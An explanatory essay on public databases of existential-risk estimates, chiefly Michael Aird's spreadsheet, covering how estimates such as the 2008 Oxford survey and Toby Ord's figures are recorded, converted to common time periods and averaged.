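# Living databases of open research questions and existential-risk estimates

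## What these databases are and why they were made

Researchers who worry about the long-term future keep public lists of unanswered research questions, and others of the probabilities people have put on human extinction and comparable disasters. Both kinds of list are living databases, meaning that their keepers intend to correct and extend them indefinitely, unlike a journal paper, which stays as it was when it came out. One example is the spreadsheet of risk estimates that Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum under his user name, MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*. Anyone can suggest an addition or correction by leaving a comment, and Aird, as curator, decides what goes in.

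The collections grew out of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might work on preventing engineered pandemics mainly because the worst of them could leave no later generations. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. Extinction is the obvious case, but *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a Cambridge review, also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of a podcast interview, adds survival under a permanent dystopian regime.

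Extinction risk, a part of existential risk, is the chance that every human dies, for example from an asteroid impact. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of a worldwide disaster that kills very many people, whether or not humanity recovers. If a nuclear war killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

### Scattered questions and borrowed numbers

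Open research questions are scattered across institutes' agendas, forum threads and the backs of books. Someone looking for a project sees only a few of these lists, and two people can spend months on the same question without knowing it. People who compile the lists also lose track of them. For example, the research group AI Impacts made lists of promising projects in 2015 and 2018, and Aird, who catalogued such lists, had not checked how much the two overlap.

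With estimates the trouble is nearly the reverse. Few numbers circulate, and everybody leans on the same ones. A forum thread, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* (2018), shows how this looked to someone who needed a figure. The writer wanted to tell people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, had settled on roughly 10%, and listed four sources:

- an informal survey from 2008, with a median answer of 19%;
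- the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰);
- a Vox article, which cited the survey;
- a 2016 report on global catastrophic risks, which cited the survey and Stern.

So four citations came down to two numbers, apart from a 5% in the Vox article that the writer could not trace.

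SJ Beard, a philosopher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explained in a reply that one of the two, Stern's, was not meant as an estimate. Stern needed a discount rate, which sets how quickly the weight given to future benefits falls over time. He thought the only good reason to give future wellbeing less weight was that humanity might not survive to enjoy it, and on Beard's account he chose the highest extinction rate that would not strike his readers as alarmist. Another commenter calculated that if this rate held forever, civilisation would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

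That left the survey.

### The 2008 survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire that went round a conference in Oxford in July of that year. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the university. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and the report lists the median of the answers:

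| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
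| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall | n/a | n/a | 19% |

The 19% is a separate median, not the sum of the rows above it. Those rows add up to about 17.6%, which counts nuclear war twice, once by itself and once among all wars. The estimates also depend greatly on how a catastrophe is defined. For a natural pandemic, the median guess for a billion deaths is a hundred times the median guess for extinction.

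Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat these results with caution. They had left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean "zero" rather than "no opinion", in which case the published medians are too high. They also expected cognitive biases to have affected the answers, including the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind.

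Their report does not say how many people answered. Aird's announcement gives the number as thirteen, citing the appendix to Beard, Rowe and Fox's *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2019). If all thirteen answered the overall question, the famous 19% is one attendee's guess, the seventh-highest. Beard and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee that participants in a conference survey judged independently of one another. Aird also quotes the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who said the survey's estimates were probably "highly subjective and unreliable". Nobody had corrected for response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't, or calibrated the respondents by checking beforehand how well their stated probabilities matched real outcomes.

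People still used the numbers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves based one of their three estimates on the survey's pandemic figures. Aird found references to the survey in three articles by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In October 2021, thirteen years after the conference, Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still carried the table of extinction risks, along with the warning to take them with a grain of salt. Aird was willing to bet that most of his readers had seen the survey's extinction estimates, and he believed that they had played a part in his own change of career. He was guessing about a forum's readership, but the citations make his guess plausible.

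In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in which he put the total risk at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. Aird expected people to rely on Ord's figures as they had relied on the survey, perhaps for another dozen years. Ord's 17% covers every existential catastrophe up to 2120, while the survey's 19% covers only extinction before 2100, so the two figures don't quite confirm each other. Ord warned that his numbers should convey only the right order of magnitude, and Aird copied this warning into the database beside the figure.

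The prediction seems to have been at least partly right. *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a later set of slides on collecting such estimates, names reliance on "just 2008 GCR survey or just Precipice" as a common problem.

### From a literature appendix to a living database

More estimates existed than most people knew about. According to CSER's *Databases of existential risk estimates*, Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compiled their collection between 2017 and 2020. An early version, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), describes how they began with three existing catalogues of literature, followed up the works cited there and asked colleagues. The finished review covers 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. However, it was material for a paper on methods and appeared in an appendix to a journal article,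 where most people wouldn't look for an estimate.

Aird had already started his own spreadsheet when he came across the appendix. He wondered whether it made his work pointless, but a comparison persuaded him that it did not. Most of the estimates in the appendix were missing from Ord's book. The appendix lacked Ord's figures, perhaps because it had appeared a couple of months before the book, and it left out informal sources such as 80,000 Hours articles. On 15 April 2020, Aird published a database that combined the two sets of estimates. According to a note in the spreadsheet, he left out Stern's famous figure because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

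Aird gave two reasons for the project. The first was that people were making large decisions on too little information: whether to put longtermism ahead of other causes, whether to put existential risk ahead of other longtermist work, and above all which risks to worry about most. The second was that the few numbers they did have were probably distorting their judgement, through anchoring and information cascades. In anchoring, a number someone has already seen pulls their own later estimate towards it. In an information cascade, people adopt a view because others hold it, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

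The value of extra information is disputed. In the 2018 thread, Gregory Lewis, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that the overall level of risk matters much for action. The case for working on existential risk seemed about the same to him whether the chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, because it depends on other things, such as how much anyone can do about the risk. He thought that each risk's share of the total matters more, and that people can judge whether AI is more worrying than nuclear war without assigning a probability to either.

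Another commenter disagreed. At the high end of that range, the cheapest ways of reducing the risk would also be very good ways of saving people alive today, so the case for reducing it would hardly depend on concern for future generations. At the low end, a longtermist might do better to work on changes to the future unrelated to extinction. The commenter seems right about the overall level, but Lewis's point about shares still holds, so a database is probably most useful when it lets readers compare risks.

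Aird hoped that a wide spread of estimates would limit anchoring, because it would "throw anchors in many directions" and they would roughly cancel out. This works less well when estimates aren't independent, and these mostly aren't. Aird warns on the spreadsheet's front sheet that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers or talked at length, so twenty entries represent fewer than twenty separate opinions. He also took a simpler precaution that may work better, which was to open the announcement with a link to a blank copy of the questions so that readers can write down their own guesses before seeing anyone else's.

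Aird claimed that the numbers are probably much better than nothing, or than a word like "plausible". He did not claim that they were good, and he listed reasons to doubt them, including the absence of any past human extinction to learn from and the likelihood that people who estimate these risks are more pessimistic than average. Beard was more reluctant. After compiling the catalogue, Beard wrote in the 2018 thread of an overwhelming sense that it is sometimes best not to put this kind of number on risks, partly because commentators drop the uncertainty range and repeat a single figure.

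The database took little time to build, but nobody had been responsible for making one. In 2021, Aird looked back and found it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like it had existed before, given that he was a newcomer who had been posting on the forum for less than four months when he built it.

In the same month, Aird posted a directory of other people's collections of open questions. He hoped readers would find something in it to investigate, and he asked them to point out any collections he had missed.

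A third project, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), is a living bibliography of research on existential and global catastrophic risk. A chapter about it in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) describes a combination of crowdsourcing and machine learning.

### Who they are for

The question directory is for researchers choosing a project, who are also one audience for the estimates. CSER describes the enlarged database as a repository of the field's collective judgement and an aid for people working out how they would make their own estimates.

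Funders want such numbers and have paid for them. Carl Shulman reported in the 2018 thread that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had, at his suggestion, commissioned forecasts of nuclear war to help it assess work on nuclear risk. The firm Good Judgment picked forecasters with strong records, and their median estimate was a 2% chance of a fatal nuclear attack by a state before 2021.

The slides on collecting estimates single out policy staff as hard to reach. Their author asks how to get decision-makers to use such a database at all, including those with no tie to effective altruism, the movement around doing the most good that evidence allows. At least one policy staffer has used the database. Risto Uuk, who was writing about existential risks for the Foresight Centre, a think tank at the Estonian parliament, told Aird in February 2021 that it had led him to a couple of sources he had not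 seen before.

These readers need different things from a number, and Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses. Someone weighing the costs and benefits of a precaution needs the probability to be about right. Someone deciding which of two risks to tackle first needs only to know how they rank. A group trying to start joint work may need only a figure everyone can accept for now, and Rowe and Beard place Stern's figure in this category. Moving a number from one use to another is risky, as when Stern's placeholder was cited as evidence in a forum post twelve years later. CSER advises particular caution with figures presented to the public, because less scrupulous writers can easily sensationalise even a responsible account.

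## Recording a single risk estimate

A figure such as "5%" is no use to a reader who doesn't know who gave it, when, and what event it refers to. In the May 2020 version of his spreadsheet, Aird (2020) gave each estimate one row, with columns for the estimator, the date, what they were estimating, the estimate, its source, whether Aird had properly read that source, whether Beard, Rowe and Fox's appendix also had the estimate, and other notes. He grouped the rows by cause, under headings such as AI, nuclear and climate change.

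He also divided the rows among three sheets. The main sheet is for unconditional estimates, which give the chance, all things considered, of existential catastrophe or something close to it. It has five extra columns, filled in only for estimates of total risk: the number of years covered, the probability, its yearly and century equivalents, and a subjective weighting for quality. The second sheet is for conditional estimates, which hold only if something else happens first. The third is for less extreme outcomes, such as a nuclear war that humanity might survive.

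Ord's figures for nuclear war appear on all three sheets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century (third sheet) and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential (second sheet). Multiplying them gives the 0.1% on the main sheet (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). Anyone who copied the 2% without its condition would overstate Ord's estimate of the risk twentyfold. His 10% for AI is likewise the product of a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

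### What the fields are for

A full entry needs ten pieces of information, and Aird's layout has a place for most of them:

| Field | Where Aird put it | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Own column | Counting one person's view twice |
| Date | Own column | Starting "the next century" in the wrong year |
| Exact wording of the event | Own column, often as a quotation | Mixing extinction with collapse, or with a billion deaths |
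| Time horizon | Inside the wording; for total risk, also a column of years | Comparing a yearly risk with a risk per century |
| Number as first expressed | In brackets after a percentage | Reading a rough "1 in 6" as an exact 17% |
| Condition | Choice of sheet | Quoting the risk given a war as the risk overall |
| Method | No column; sometimes in the notes | Trusting a guess as much as a model |
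| Source | Own column, often a link | Repeating a number that nobody can check |
| Whether the curator has read the source | Own column: yes, no or "sort-of" | Passing on someone else's misreading |
| Notes | Own column | Losing the estimator's caveats |

An entry sometimes needs to record more than the estimator's name. One of Aird's labels is "Anders Sandberg, adapting Denkenberger's model". David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after a global disaster, had estimated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential by about 0.29% each year. Sandberg's version of the model gave about 0.051%. For a 10% shortfall in agriculture, Denkenberger's estimate was 0.15% and Sandberg's was 0.00023%. The label shows that the two sets of estimates are not independent and that they differ because of what Sandberg changed in the model.

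Dates matter most for forecasts that keep changing. On 3 July 2019, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was a 1% chance that no humans would be alive on 1 January 2100, while the mean was 8%. Aird recorded the day and both averages. He seems to have made a dating error with estimates by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, which come from a single web page but are dated 2020 on one sheet and 2019 on another.

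The wording of the event probably causes the most trouble. "Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people. Aird warns on the front sheet that it is often hard to know exactly what someone is estimating. When a commenter asked for forecasts that are easier to compare, he answered that he might work on clarity first. He mainly handles the problem by quoting the source's own words. For example, a 2016 paper by Fergus Simpson gave a figure of 0.2% a year for "global catastrophic risk", which Beard and colleagues seem to have treated as an extinction risk. Aird copied Simpson's phrase into the row and noted the discrepancy.

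Converting everything to percentages makes rows easier to scan, but it can hide what the estimator meant. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation odds of "no better than fifty-fifty" of surviving the century, so his 50% is a minimum for the risk. Estimates originally given as percentages can also be ambiguous. Ord guessed that taking climate change out of the next century would reduce existential risk by "between about 0.1% and 1%". The reduction would be 0.017 to 0.17 percentage points if he meant a share of his 17% total, or 0.1 to 1 if he meant percentage points. Ord had also said that climate change was somewhat more dangerous as a contributor to other risks than as a direct cause, which he put at 0.1%. Only the second reading fits this, so Aird chose it and explained why in the notes.

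The column on whether Aird had read the source is unusual and has been useful. According to Beard and colleagues' appendix, the 2008 survey gave no time frame for its questions about individual risks. Aird had read the survey's report, saw that the questions concerned the period before 2100, and wrote next to each row that he thought the appendix was wrong. Where the answer is "no", readers know they are relying on a second-hand account.

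Aird also kept a list of numbers he left out, with his reasons. For instance, the AI researcher Andrew Critch said he would bet at 99.99% that no asteroid will wipe out humanity this century, but Aird suspected that Critch had given the number offhand to make a point. A list like this keeps the next curator who finds the remark from adding it.

### Estimates that don't fit the layout

In July 2020, a reader suggested adding a remark by the physicist Frank Tipler, who had told the writer William Poundstone that he thought "we humans will be wiped out this century". Aird, posting as MichaelA, added the quotation and left the estimate column blank. He could have entered "above 50%", since people who say that something will happen usually think it more likely than not. But he wasn't confident that Tipler meant this. Tipler may only have wanted people to pay more attention to the danger, or may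 have meant the end of civilisation rather than extinction. Leaving the cell blank seems right, because any number would have been Aird's own estimate. But no average can include a blank, so the database's totals will leave out people who hold strong views but don't put numbers on them.

Aird logged Stuart Armstrong's estimate of the chance that humanity won't survive AI as "50, 40, or 33%". The numbers come from a filmed interview in 2014 with Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He first indicated a two-thirds chance of survival, which gives the 33%. He then changed his answer to 50% for an AI that is "actually superintelligent" and a 60% chance of survival for AI in general, which gives the 40%. The entry therefore combines estimates for two different cases with an earlier answer that he revised, rather than giving a range. Separate rows for the 50% and the 40%,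 with the 33% in the notes, would have been clearer. Armstrong also said that his number "fluctuates a lot", and it isn't clear whether he was talking about extinction alone.

Peter McIntyre, writing about nuclear security for 80,000 Hours in 2016, referred to a significant nuclear war in the next 200 years. The 200 may be a typo, because 80,000 Hours usually considers the next 100 years or the 21st century. If it is, the risk per year is roughly twice as high as the text implies. Aird kept both possibilities in the row, as "200 [or 100?] years". He calculated the estimate itself, a loss of 0.6–6% of humanity's future potential, by multiplying two of McIntyre's figures, 2–20% and 30%, and warned that he might have misinterpreted them. A curator could probably resolve both doubts by writing to McIntyre.

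Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation supplied rows for almost every cause, all of them about "infinite impact". The term means that civilisation collapses and never recovers, or that all human life ends. Their 0.005% for nuclear war over the next 100 years is therefore not an estimate of extinction alone, and extinction could account for any share of it, from none to all. It also isn't quite an estimate of existential risk, because the definition leaves out a permanent dystopia. However, the wording doesn't explain every disagreement. The 2008 survey's median for extinction by nuclear war was 1%, which is 200 times as high even though extinction is a narrower event.

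### How the estimator reached the number

Aird's layout has no column for method, so he sends readers to the appendix where Beard and colleagues recorded the method and evidence behind each estimate. The appendix doesn't cover the estimates Aird added himself. One of these is from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. Christiano called this "kind of a random number", but readers will learn that only from the notes.

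Beard and colleagues sorted ten methods into four families and judged each by four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the little evidence there is, and uncertainty is how well it deals with doubt. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could apply it. Utility is whether the results help people to choose policies and explain them to others. The ratings are informal, and an asterisk marks those that the three were less sure of:

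| Family | Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Modelling | Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Modelling | Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Modelling | Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Modelling | Adapting large models | High | High | Very low | High |
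| Subjective | One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Subjective | Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Structured | Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured | Enhanced solicitation | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Structured | Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Analytical methods don't need evidence about any particular hazard. In his version of the doomsday argument, the astrophysicist Richard Gott assumed that we live at a random moment in the history of our species, which is about 200,000 years old. This gives a 2.5% chance that we are in the last fortieth of that history, with at most about 5,100 years left (200,000 ÷ 39). Simpson's version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues thought such arguments could at most provide a starting point, which should then be revised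 using evidence.

Models start from observable things. The simplest count past events, such as asteroid impacts, or multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Even a simple model leaves a lot of room for judgement. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used one to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, combining the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Ron Fouchier used the same model for the same risk, and his estimate differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

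Fault trees are more elaborate. The modeller works backwards from the final failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Bayesian networks also allow for causes that influence one another, but nobody had yet applied one directly to existential risk. Adapting a large existing model, such as a climate model, scored best on every criterion except accessibility. Adapting one takes specialists, and most of these models were not designed for extreme outcomes.

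Opinion was the most common basis for estimates. Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied on it at least in part, including every source on AI. Structured methods are meant to improve the opinions people give. In one unpublished project, David Manheim asked experts on infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked what fundamental reason ruled it out and had them think through the properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still considered it impossible, and that expert could now give a reason, which was that public health measures would always be enough.

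Every method scored low or very low on at least one criterion, so Beard and colleagues recommended choosing one to suit the purpose. They were more critical of how people used the methods than of the methods themselves. Researchers often cite weak estimates when better ones exist. For example, existential risk researchers widely cite Robert Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Few people who gave subjective estimates had done any calibration training, which takes a few hours, or stated how uncertain they were. Beard and colleagues blamed concern for reputation, because admitting doubt makes estimators seem less credible and explaining their reasoning makes it easier to attack.

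One suggestion is to follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors report how likely something is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgement. A risk database could do the same with one column for method and another for confidence.

### From an event to a catastrophe

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), wrote a reply to the review and summarised it in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He objected that the probability of an existential catastrophe cannot be separated from the severity of the event behind it. Aird quotes his formula in a forum post, also called *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*:

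P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that some event happens, such as a nuclear war. P₂ is the probability that the harm from it then reaches the threshold for an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimates for nuclear war are 5% for P₁ and 2% for P₂. To estimate P₂, a researcher has to study the aftermath, including how well the survivors cope, which is very different from estimating how often wars start. Beard and colleagues set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, but most of the studies in their review don't estimate the chance of reaching it. Baum argued that those studies therefore don't quantify existential catastrophe as the review defines it.

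Aird added that nobody knows where the threshold is. It is unclear, for example, whether humanity would recover if every state collapsed and 99% of people died. An estimate of P₂ therefore combines uncertainty about how bad the event would be with uncertainty about how bad it would have to be to cross the threshold. Readers can't see either uncertainty in an entry that gives only the final product.

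Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, and concluded that there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off but held that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original review supports this, since a few hours of calibration training or a written account of one's reasoning takes little effort. They also raised the concern that calling something an "existential catastrophe" can be partly a value judgement. Unlike the number of deaths, which is a question of fact, whether the survivors have lost their potential depends partly on what one thinks a good future is.

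Disaster researchers split risk up differently. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply their scheme to existential risk:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it. Exposure is how, and how widely, the two come into contact. A supervolcanic eruption, for example, is a hazard. Exposure to it depends on how much of the world's farmland loses sunlight, and vulnerability depends on how much food is stored and whether countries share it. The formula is probably more useful as a checklist than for arithmetic, because exposure and vulnerability have no obvious units.

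According to CSER, the original review concentrated on hazards, partly because this made it clearer what each probability meant. Decker's figure, for example, is an estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt. Humanity might survive an eruption, so the figure is only an upper limit on the risk of extinction from one. The conditional estimates that Aird added later, such as Ord's 2%, include some vulnerability and exposure.

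A list of hazards can also make the total risk look too small. Liu and colleagues argue that humanity may be more likely to die out in slow or indirect ways, in which weak institutions and several lesser problems combine. These have no single event to estimate, so they are easy to leave out of a spreadsheet with one heading per cause.

### Whether the estimate assumes a response

An unconditional estimate also includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe. Ord allowed for humanity starting to take the risks seriously. His numbers would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, with concern and spending staying at today's levels, but he thought that would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. He compared humanity to someone heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, who will probably remove one in time. Aird considered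 reading this as an estimate of 2 in 6 under business as usual, but put it on his list of omissions because Ord may have meant it only as an illustration.

Beard and colleagues, on the other hand, generally assumed that the estimates they reviewed describe business as usual. Aird's main sheet combines those estimates with Ord's and has no column for this difference in assumptions. Two people who agree about how dangerous a technology is could therefore have different numbers in the database because one expects more effort to control it.

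A commenter on Aird's announcement, ofer, argued that unconditional estimates are not directly relevant to decisions. Aird agreed that the most useful estimates would come in pairs, such as the total risk this century if effective altruists do nothing about it and the risk if a decent fraction of them spend their careers on it. But he said he would act differently if he learned that AI was 100 times as risky as engineered pandemics than if he learned the reverse. ofer replied that this matters only because a high overall estimate suggests that the risk would be high if nobody did more.

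To show why the distinction matters, ofer imagined Alice telling Bob that everyone has a 5% chance of dying together from some cause. The 5% already accounts for whatever Bob and the rest of humanity will do about it, so he can either accept it as fate or decide that Alice is a crackpot. If she tells him that the risk is 10% unless humanity takes it seriously, he is more likely to think about it. Aird answered that Alice could explain that her 5% is a forecast, and that the risk would be 1% if people tried harder than she expects. He also pointed out that the risk might be 10% if humanity ignores the problem and still 10% if it tries as hard as it can. This is a strong reply, because Bob can't tell whether effort would help from ofer's conditional number without a second number to compare it with.

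Baum thinks many decisions don't require a numerical risk estimate. He says in the GCRI summary that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. But most precautions cost money, so a funder needs to know how much risk the money would remove.

Shah's estimates come closest to providing this. He put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by working against humans at about 5%, or about 10% without additional intervention by longtermists. The difference suggests that longtermists' work removes about five percentage points of risk. However, Aird wasn't sure whether the 10% assumes no additional work by longtermists or no work by them at all. The five points would reflect only future work in the first case, but would also include past work in the second.

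## Comparing and combining estimates

Readers can't compare most entries directly because the estimates cover different lengths of time. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. W. Wells, writing on human survivability in 2009, put it at 0.3–0.4% a year. Wells's number is about a hundred times smaller, but it implies a larger risk over the same period.

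### Converting to the same period

The usual solution is to assume a constant annual hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate is h, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. Someone who estimates a risk of p over T years thinks humanity will get through them with probability 1 − p. Setting the two equal gives the yearly rate:

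h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

The risk over a century is then:

1 − (1 − p)^(100/T)

The 2008 Oxford survey's median of 19% covered the 92 years to 2100, so it converts to 0.23% a year and 20.5% a century. Rees's 50% over 97 years becomes 51.1% a century. For small risks, simply multiplying or dividing by the number of years is almost as accurate. For larger risks, multiplying gives too high a figure because it ignores the chance that extinction has already happened in an earlier year. Multiplying Wells's annual 0.35% by 100 gives 35%, while the formula gives 29.6%.

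The May 2020 version of Aird's spreadsheet has these conversions for eight estimates of total risk, including one by the philosopher William MacAskill:

| Estimator | Event | Estimate | Years | Per year | Per century | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Existential catastrophe | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.25% | 1 |
| Metaculus (median) | Extinction | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.25% | 3 |
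| Leslie | Extinction | 30% | 500 | 0.07% | 6.89% | 1 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 17% | 100 | 0.19% | 17.00% | 1 |
| Simpson | Global catastrophe | 0.2% | 1 | 0.20% | 18.14% | 1 |
| 2008 survey | Extinction | 19% | 92 | 0.23% | 20.47% | 10 |
| Wells | Extinction | 0.35% | 1 | 0.35% | 29.57% | 1 |
| Rees | End of present civilisation | 50% | 97 | 0.71% | 51.06% | 1 |

### When the risk isn't constant

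Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% risk this century and that all of it falls in the next 15 years, because they expect a dangerous technology to arrive soon and people to then either lose control of it or make it safe. A curator could correctly enter this as 10% over 100 years or as 10% over 15 years. The formula would convert the first entry to only 1.6% for the next 15 years and the second to about 50% for the century, although the person's estimate for both periods is 10%.

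Leslie's row has the same weakness. His 6.89% assumes the danger is spread evenly over five centuries. If he thought most of it lay in the first, his figure for this century could be close to 30%.

Extending short-term forecasts over longer periods may instead overstate the risk, as 80,000 Hours warns in *Nuclear weapons*, its guide for people considering work on the problem. The guide extends eight estimates of the chance of nuclear conflict to 2100, with results from 19% to 81.5%. The highest comes from US senator Richard Lugar's survey of experts, published in 2005, whose median answer was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. That is equivalent to 2.21% a year, and the guide applies this rate through 2100 even though the ten years passed without an attack. The guide's author guesses that rates above 1% are a little too high for an average year.

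The formula doesn't always work, even when the yearly estimate is right. At 1.1% a year, the chance of nuclear war over a century is 67%. But if the estimator chose 1.1% because they think the true rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 2%, the chance is lower. Over a century those rates give 18% and 87%, which average 52%. The 67% is too high because each year without a war is some evidence that the lower rate is the true one.

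### Choosing an average

The eight century figures have an arithmetic mean of 18.2%, a median of 17.6% and a geometric mean of odds of 11.1%.

The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by eight. It is best suited to cases where you trust the estimators but can't tell which is right. In the example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. The drawback is that high estimates dominate. Rees's estimate makes up more than a third of the total in the table, and without it the mean falls to 13.5%. The order of the steps also matters, since averaging the yearly rates before converting them gives 19.9%.

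The median is the middle value. With eight entries, it is halfway between the fourth and fifth, which here are Ord's and Simpson's. It suits a list that may contain jokes, typing errors or wild guesses. Removing Rees's estimate lowers it only to 17.0%. But the median doesn't reflect how far the other estimates are from the middle, so it would be the same if MacAskill had said one in a billion.

For the geometric mean of odds, each probability p first becomes odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. The next step is to multiply the n odds together and take the nth root:

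O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

The combined probability is O/(1 + O). For the eight entries O is about 0.125, which gives the 11.1%. For the two experts who said 10% and 1%, the result is 3.2%.

The geometric mean of odds responds to proportional differences, which matter a lot when probabilities are small. Estimates of 1% and 0.01% differ by a factor of a hundred, but their arithmetic mean hardly changes if the second estimate drops to 0.0001%. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. The arithmetic mean does not. If two experts say 1% and 10%, and both then learn something that doubles the odds of the event, updating before averaging gives 10.1% and updating afterwards gives 10.4%. The geometric mean of odds has also done well on forecasting questions with known answers, though few of those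 questions were about rare events decades away. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends it as the default, with exceptions.

The weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that one very low estimate can pull it down sharply, and a single estimate of exactly zero would make it zero. Gott's doomsday argument is in the spreadsheet but has no century figure, because the sheet has a question mark where it needs a number. His 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years would convert to 0.05% a century. Adding it would lower the arithmetic mean from 18.2% to 16.2% and the median to 17.0%, but it would cut the geometric mean of odds from 11.1% to 6.3%, even though Beard, Rowe and Fox rated such arguments very low for rigour.

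The arithmetic mean suits cases where estimators have much the same evidence but disagree about what it implies, while the geometric mean makes more sense when each has separate evidence. The people in the database seem closer to the first case, so I would not replace the arithmetic mean of 18.2% with the geometric mean of 11.1%. But the argument isn't strong enough to justify leaving out either number.

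The choice of summary can also create or remove apparent disagreements. 80,000 Hours lists two summaries of a 2022 tournament's forecasts of near-extinction by nuclear war. The nuclear experts' median was 0.55%, while their geometric mean of odds was 0.08%. For superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), the figures were 0.07% and 0.03%. Comparing the experts' geometric mean of 0.08% with the superforecasters' median of 0.07% would make the two groups appear to agree.

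Of the eight estimates in the table, four are about extinction, two about existential catastrophe, one about global catastrophe and one about the end of present civilisation. No averaging rule can fix these differences, so the 18.2% average isn't the probability of any particular event. Aird's slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, list this kind of mixing as a common problem, along with relying only on arithmetic means.

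### Weights and shared opinions

The slides also warn against giving weak sources the same weight as strong ones. The spreadsheet has a column for weights, but the averages at the bottom don't use it. Applying the weights changes the arithmetic mean to 17.5% and the geometric mean of odds to 12.2%. The weighted median becomes 20.5%, which is the 2008 survey's figure, because the survey carries 10 of the total weight of 19. That is a lot for an informal questionnaire with about thirteen respondents. Simpson's doomsday argument has the same weight as Ord's estimate.

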